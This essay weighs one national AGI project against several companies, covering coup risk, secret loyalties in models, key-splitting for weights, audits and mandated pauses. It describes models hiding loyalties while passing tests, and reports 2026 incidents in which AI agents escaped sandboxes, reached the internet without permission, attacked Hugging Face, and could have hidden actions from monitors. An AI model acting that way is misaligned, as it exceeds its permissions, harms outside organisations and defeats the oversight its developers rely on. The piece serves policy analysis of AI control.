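| A leader uses AI to win elections and wear down opponents | Easier if only his side has the best models | Opponents can buy similar help |

A model with a secret loyalty would behave normally in tests while working for someone else, like a spy. Today it would be very difficult to build one without many employees noticing. If AI systems did all the research, one person could order them to put the loyalty into the next model, which would then put it into its own successor. The people who might have noticed the change would have left the company years before the army bought a copy.

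*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from the research organisation Forethought, gives broader reasons why one project would concentrate power. With no competitors, a project would have more resources and fewer people able to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would be weaker. And it would grow closer to the government, because a president can give one project far more attention than each of five.

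Forethought's best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of these dangers. It calls its note rough and the question very unclear, and warns against being very confident that centralising would be good. It might change its mind if someone designed a project that could sell advanced AI widely and still resist a coup, or if the risk of losing control of AI turned out to be much greater than it thinks. It also expects the difference between a good and a bad national project to matter more than the choice between one project and several.

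Davidson and colleagues sound more worried. They call the risk of a small group seizing power "alarmingly high" but give no probability, and they think precautions could make it very low. Davidson and Hadshar also wrote the 2024 note, so the two works are not independent.

Neither work treats a single project as inevitable. If developing AGI cost each developer $100 billion and total sales were $250 billion, two developers who split the sales equally would each earn $125 billion, so both could stay in business. Rising costs might therefore reduce the field to a few developers rather than one.

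### A president or a chief executive

Leaving AGI development to several companies would not remove the danger, because a chief executive might secretly control the strongest system. Executives have wide freedom inside their own companies, and outsiders know little about models that a company uses only internally. Voters also cannot remove an executive, whereas a president faces elections, impeachment and a two-term limit.

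The president, however, already has an army, prosecutors and intelligence agencies that take his orders. A company executive would have to deceive or defeat them. A national project would add the best AI to the president's powers, and its director might still have plans of his own. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, the head of an American government project makes the army's systems secretly loyal to himself, then surrounds the White House with robots.

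More companies also mean more people who might attempt a coup. Suppose each of four chief executives has a 2% chance of trying, and rivals with similar AI stop nine attempts in ten. The chance of a successful coup is then about 0.8%. If the head of a single project is just as likely to try, but half of such attempts succeed, the chance is 1%. These numbers are invented, and a small change reverses the result. If rivals stopped only eight attempts in ten, the chance with four companies would be about 1.6%, higher than with a single project.

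So the case for several companies depends on their staying close in capability, which may not last. Davidson puts a 40% chance on software improvements alone producing three years' progress in the first four months after AI takes over AI research. A company four months ahead might then have no real rivals, and its chief executive would face fewer formal checks than a president does.

Forethought suggests ways to stop a leading company from pulling too far ahead. A law could require the company to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also require the company to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. The rivals would stay behind but be close enough to examine the leader's work. The drawback is that more organisations would hold weights that spies want to steal.

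### Dividing control

Harris and Harris want a national project to have something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. The American nuclear chain requires more than one officer to launch a missile, but nobody can veto the president's order. To prevent unchecked use, an AGI project would also need to divide authority among its leaders.

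One way is to encrypt the weights and split the key among five people, so that any three can unlock them. The mathematics is easiest to see in a version where any two people are enough. The key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person knows a different point elsewhere on the line. Two people can combine their points to draw the line and find the key, but one person can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height.

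This protects stored weights, but whoever runs an unlocked model can still misuse it, so the keyholders should also have to approve new training runs and large allotments of computing power. Davidson and colleagues would take a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. They would also have separate teams write the model's rules, prepare its training data and train it, so that no one acting alone could plant a secret loyalty in it.

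A president who could dismiss all the keyholders could replace them with loyalists. Davidson and colleagues suggest that Congress approve both appointments and dismissals. The Senate already confirms appointments, but since 1926 the Supreme Court has rejected attempts to give Congress a role in dismissing executive officials. A congressional committee probably couldn't hold a veto over training runs either, because the Court struck down a veto by one house of Congress in 1983 and its reasoning also applies to committees.

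*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a board of technical experts instead. Congress would pass a law giving the board power to block new training runs and to stop a model from getting wider permissions. This arrangement looks more likely to survive a court challenge, although the president would probably choose the members.

#### Congress and the auditors

Congress could still oversee the project closely if its members had expert help. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could not properly assess a secret surveillance programme because the rules forbade him to consult his staff or a lawyer. A member briefed on a new model's hacking capabilities would have the same problem without expert help. Staff with security clearances could read the project's records and question its researchers.

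Fisher argues in *Liberty by Design* that new laws will not restrain a government that has superintelligence unless legislators and judges can use AI to oversee it. Twenty staff members could not read the records of a million AI agents, but they could have a model search them for orders that bypassed the board. The model would have to come from another developer, or at least be a separately audited copy, since a disloyal model could hide the evidence.

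To look for secret loyalties, the auditors in the White House accord would need access to the model's training data as well as a chance to question it. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Marks and colleagues asked several teams to find a model's hidden objective. Teams with access to the training data found it, and a team that could only question the model did not. Auditors would also need to understand the latest methods, and in a single project far ahead of everyone else, the only people who did might be those under investigation.

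Sharing the models would also help to balance power. Davidson and colleagues would give Congress, the courts and all major parties access to AI that is good at legal and political strategy, while restricting AI for weapons design to a few agencies under joint supervision. If a president's lawyers used AI to find a loophole in an election law, opponents could use the same model to prepare a challenge. Each new group of users would make leaks more likely, though users could query the model without holding its weights.

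Warnings also have to reach someone who isn't part of the plot. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends protected channels for dissent, in which a representative could argue a researcher's case anonymously. For emergencies, it proposes a system modeled on CRITIC, which the United States uses to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to under one. But the project's alerts would go to its board, its internal monitors and officials in the executive branch. Congressional leaders of both parties should receive them too, in case those officials are misusing their power.

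#### Models that refuse

The most direct substitute for a soldier who would refuse to join a coup is an AI system that would also refuse. Developers already train models to follow written rules, and Davidson and colleagues want those rules to forbid helping with coups, evading security or planting secret loyalties.

It is hard to write rules for which orders a military AI should obey. Suppose the president and a court disagree about whether an emergency decree is legal, and each orders the army's AI to ignore the other. The AI might also be on an isolated network where its only news comes from the president's staff, who could invent a foreign attack. Or it might follow the letter of the law and accept a loophole that any human officer would reject as absurd.

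Commanders object that a model might refuse in the middle of a legitimate operation, a concern that came up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. As a compromise, the model could pause a doubtful order and ask a second official, or a judge if there is time, while alerting people outside the chain of command. This would work better for an order to surround a parliament than for an order to shoot down a missile. Whoever controls the model's weights can also train it not to refuse, so this safeguard depends on the safeguards that divide control of the weights.

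### The Atomic Energy Act

Congress faced a similar problem after Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the bomb programme from the Army to a commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The commission owned the country's fissile material and the plants that made it. It also controlled atomic secrets and had custody of the bombs, though the president could order it to hand them to the military.

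The Act also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Each house supplied nine members, no more than five of them from one party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee had its own staff and could study secret work that other members of Congress never saw.

This arrangement sometimes worked very well. In late 1960, members of the committee toured NATO bases in Europe with a physicist from Los Alamos and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by little more than a lone sentry. Their report helped persuade President Kennedy in 1962 to order locks for such weapons. An AGI committee would need the same freedom to bring its own expert on site visits and check who could actually give orders to a model.

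Over time, though, the committee became an advocate for the industry it oversaw. Its chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb after the commission's scientific advisers recommended against a crash programme. Later the committee promoted nuclear power while the commission both promoted and regulated it. Congress split up the commission in 1974 and abolished the committee in 1977. A committee whose members had staked their careers on beating China to AGI might likewise be slow to accept advice to stop the project.

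Secrecy also protected the commission from embarrassment. In 1947 one of its officials ordered that papers on experiments with human subjects stay secret if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. During the Manhattan Project and shortly afterwards, doctors had injected patients with plutonium, and much of the story came out only in the 1990s. But oversight also put secrets at risk. In January 1953, on an overnight train, the physicist John Wheeler lost several pages about the hydrogen bomb from a history written by the committee's staff, and nobody found them.

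The Act's largest gap was that it decided who would make and keep atomic weapons but left the decision to use them to the president. That gap would be much larger with AGI. Unlike a hydrogen bomb, AGI could help a president draft election advertisements or choose which opponents to investigate, and the public might not notice its use.

### What allies would be owed

The 1946 Act also ended the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which Aschenbrenner takes as his model for allies. The agreement required British consent before the United States could use the bomb, and Britain gave it in July 1945. A year later the Act barred American officials from sharing atomic secrets with the British. Hardly anyone in Congress knew about the agreement. Britain decided in 1947 to build its own bomb and gave up its right of consent in 1948. Full cooperation returned only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen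 bomb.

Allies joining an AGI project should therefore want their rights set out in a public treaty that the Senate has approved, and a practical way to enforce them. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory those chips need, so both could withhold supplies if the United States broke its promises. That threat would weaken once the project had all the chips it needed. Holding part of the key needed to decrypt the model's weights would give allies leverage for longer, provided no American official had an unencrypted copy.

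Command could also be divided through voting rights. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a project run by several governments. In an interview about it, Rose Hadshar of Forethought discusses the "Intelsat model", which treats AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project. In Intelsat, the satellite consortium, the American company began with about 61% of the votes. Important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, so the company could block them but not pass them alone. Under the same rule, Washington could stop any training run but would need some allied support to start one.

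The series is work in progress, and Forethought does not plan to develop most of it further. One note includes a draft treaty, and its author tentatively thinks an international project is feasible and desirable. The US government would have to give up much control to join one, which it is least likely to do if it thinks it is winning.

An ally that used American AI in its army would need to know that the AI was not secretly loyal to Washington. The same methods that could make a model serve one executive could make it serve one country. Allied auditors would therefore need access to the training data, and the United States would have to vet those auditors itself instead of relying on an ally's vetting, as it did with Klaus Fuchs. Washington could also switch off a service on American servers during a dispute, so allies would be safer running their own copies, though each copy would give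 spies another target.

Countries outside the coalition would have no vote and no key, though Davidson and colleagues warn that whoever seized power in the leading AI country might then dominate the rest of the world. Aschenbrenner wants to promise no offensive use. Brazil, for example, would have more reason to believe that promise if an attack needed the consent of Britain and Japan as well as an order from the American president.

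## Whether one project would be safer than several

A project with trustworthy commanders could still lose control of the AI it was building. Aschenbrenner thinks this would be less likely in a national project because, unlike a company with domestic competitors, it could use part of its lead to work on safety.

### Spending a lead

In a hypothetical example, a country's best developer is six months ahead of its foreign rival, and the next model needs four months of safety work before anyone should train it. The country has either one national project or three companies, each a month ahead of the next.

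| Who stops for four months | Position afterwards |
|---|---|
| The national project | Two months ahead of the foreign rival |
| The leading company alone | Three months behind the second company and two behind the third |
| All three companies | In the same order, with the leader two months ahead of the foreign rival |

If the leading company stops alone, the country ends up five months ahead of its rival, but the company that takes the lead has skipped the safety work. If all three companies stop, they do as well as the national project. The example therefore supports stopping together, which a merger would guarantee but a law might also achieve.

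After a four-month pause, a project that started with a six-month lead would be only two months ahead, unless it had gained more ground in the meantime. If the next model also needed four months of work, the remaining lead would not cover it. The American lead may also be shorter than six months. Most estimates put it at four to seven months, and the first pause would use up a four-month lead entirely.

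Forethought notes that a merger could lengthen the American lead, because pooling chips would speed up the work. The project could then save the extra months for the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work is especially valuable. But China might merge its own developers in response, bureaucracy might slow the American project, and teams inside it might race one another.

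Another argument for a single project is that each additional developer adds to the chance of a disaster. If each of three companies had a 5% chance of losing control of its AI, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 14%. The figure would be lower if the companies used similar methods, since they would tend to succeed or fail together. A single project would lose this advantage if haste or a lack of criticism raised its own risk to 15%.

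### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had about two months of warning before its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to its August 2026 technical report. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared software service, and some reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed this. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a cyber test in which agents were doing much the same, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

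On 4 July the agents overloaded the service and it failed. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents were on the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. (METR is a non-profit that tests frontier models.)

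Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a company that failed to act on several signals. This is evidence against trusting companies to police themselves, but it is weaker evidence for a national project. Staff misjudged how serious the problem was, and OpenAI's account does not suggest that they kept the June test running to beat a competitor. A government's staff could make the same mistake. The advantage of a national project here would be a fully isolated network, which would have made the internet much harder to reach.

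The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A rule that applied only to releases would not have covered the model, whoever owned it.

Companies besides OpenAI also had problems. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, and another of its models submitted visa applications. Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

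### How long companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped some of their most important work. OpenAI's pauses mainly affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model's better attempts at a task.

| Pause | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold for longer | Smaller training runs and safety tests |
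| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Tests in which AI agents tried to break out |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |

The August pause followed the Hugging Face attack and early signs that OpenAI's next model might be dangerously good at hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the tighter security led to significant costs and delays for frontier research. The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that during that pause, OpenAI's test agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI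 fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

Anthropic's six-week delay is the best evidence that a company can hold back alone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November, less than two weeks after the company's stock-market listing. He said that no incident had caused it and that it would last longer if security had not improved enough by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The delay is longer than the one-month gap between companies in the example, so competition does not make restraint impossible.

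All three pauses are still much shorter than four months. The pauses alone don't show whether the companies needed no more time or could not take it. Three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, disclosed several weaknesses they had found in its systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

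The companies say that voluntary restraint is not enough. On 12 September the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). In November, Amodei suggested that Congress require a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" that would favour large companies.

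The problem the companies describe is real, though Sacks may be right about their interests. Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. If Meta carried on while the other four stopped, it could catch up with them, and they would have less reason to stay stopped.

An agreement to slow down could also get the companies into legal trouble. Nine days after the September statements, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow development, possibly harming their paying subscribers. Officials doubt that the companies need a special exemption to cooperate on safety. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that existing guidance on sharing cyber-threat information may not cover agreements about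 the pace of development or release dates. Companies that had merged would not have this problem, nor would companies that stopped because a law required it.

### What secrecy would remove

The public knows how many agents attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

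Even this access was limited. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR also admits that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators when it made some of its decisions about the text. A secret national project could allow much less access. It might classify the whole report, and if its agents attacked a company, that company might never learn who was responsible.

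Forethought argues that rival developers also have reasons to examine and criticize one another's systems, and to publish safety research so as to look more responsible. They may make safer products too, if customers can tell which ones are safer. A single project would lose most of this "race to the top", though Forethought does not know whether that race outweighs the pressure to cut corners on safety.

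Employees would find it harder to speak out on a classified programme. According to Ya Libnan, many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and some want to stop training new ones. If the work were classified, an employee could go to prison for telling a journalist this. US law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety through approved channels, but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

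Military aims could also override caution. The Manhattan Project accepted a very small risk that its first test, held after Germany had surrendered, would ignite the atmosphere. A panel of four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the bomb, but they had no vote. Other project scientists objected in a report and a petition to using the bomb against Japan, without effect.

An AGI project founded to beat China might have months to spare and still refuse to pause. Forethought warns that centralising AGI development could make it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time, even with a larger lead.

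### Who could stop the project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* tries to solve this by giving many people the power to stop. A training run would halt in these steps:

1. Any member of the technical staff who sees an extreme and imminent danger tells a duty officer, who stops the run. The officer is a senior employee who has no contact with the model while on duty, so the model cannot manipulate the officer.
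2. Within about an hour, the person who raised the alarm explains it to the teams that check compliance and estimate risk.
3. If they find it credible, it goes within hours to the project's board and a senior government official. The board has the final decision on whether to resume.

The president could also order a halt through the same duty officer. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power by letting anyone on the production line pull a cord to stop it. A spy could use such a power for sabotage, but requiring senior approval for longer stops would limit the damage.

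The project would also have planned stops before and after a model's initial training, before staff use the model in their own work, and before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power. At each stop, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. The board could approve it only by a supermajority. American nuclear regulators similarly require a reactor's designers to show that a large core meltdown should happen less than once in 10,000 years.

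Nobody yet knows how to make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* accepts that the rules would therefore probably force pauses and delay AGI. A pause could outlast any lead. If the board saw no safe way forward for some time, the United States would tell China that it had stopped, ideally show evidence of the danger, and seek a treaty. A national laboratory would already be working on ways to verify a treaty. That work is less sensitive, so its staff would need only lighter clearances and could work with foreign scientists.

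The proposals on staffing try to keep people from judging their own work:

- The board would be civilian, and its members would be experts in how AI could cause a catastrophe, which many machine-learning researchers are not.
- One team would estimate the risk of each step, and another would audit the project's precautions.
- Intelligence analysts would track China's data-centre electricity use, chip smuggling and leading researchers. They would work separately from the people building AGI.

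In June 2026, these rules would have let one worried OpenAI employee stop the test, at least briefly, but they would not have helped if nobody was worried. The reporting rules might have helped more, because the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realize in early July that the agents were working together. OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule. It expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

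A company can therefore adopt some of these safeguards without a national project, and a law could impose the rest. A single project adds one set of limits that no domestic competitor can undercut. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

### When each side would be right

The case for one project is strongest when the foreign rival is far behind and the domestic companies are close together. Suppose safety work required a four-month pause in development. A single project with a 12-month lead over the rival could pause and still be well ahead. With a two-month lead, it could not finish the work before the rival caught up, and only an agreement with the rival would help. But if the leading company were five months ahead of every domestic competitor, it could pause by itself, and a merger would add little.

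If several developers are building AGI, the least careful one can cause a disaster however careful the others are. As far as leadership is concerned, a single project is therefore safer if its leaders would be more cautious than the most reckless company head. That standard is fairly easy to meet, but a director whose job was to beat China might not meet it.

Critics of a single project are right if only its own managers can inspect it. A more open project, with an independent board and outside evaluators, would keep many of the benefits of criticism even without competitors. Companies, too, are open to scrutiny only as far as they allow it, and METR could investigate OpenAI only because OpenAI invited it.

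A compulsory pause for every American developer would remove most of the single project's advantage. Forethought, which leans against centralising, says its view could be wrong if regulation is very unlikely to restrain competing companies. By the end of November 2026, eleven weeks after the companies first called for a slower pace, Congress had passed no new law.
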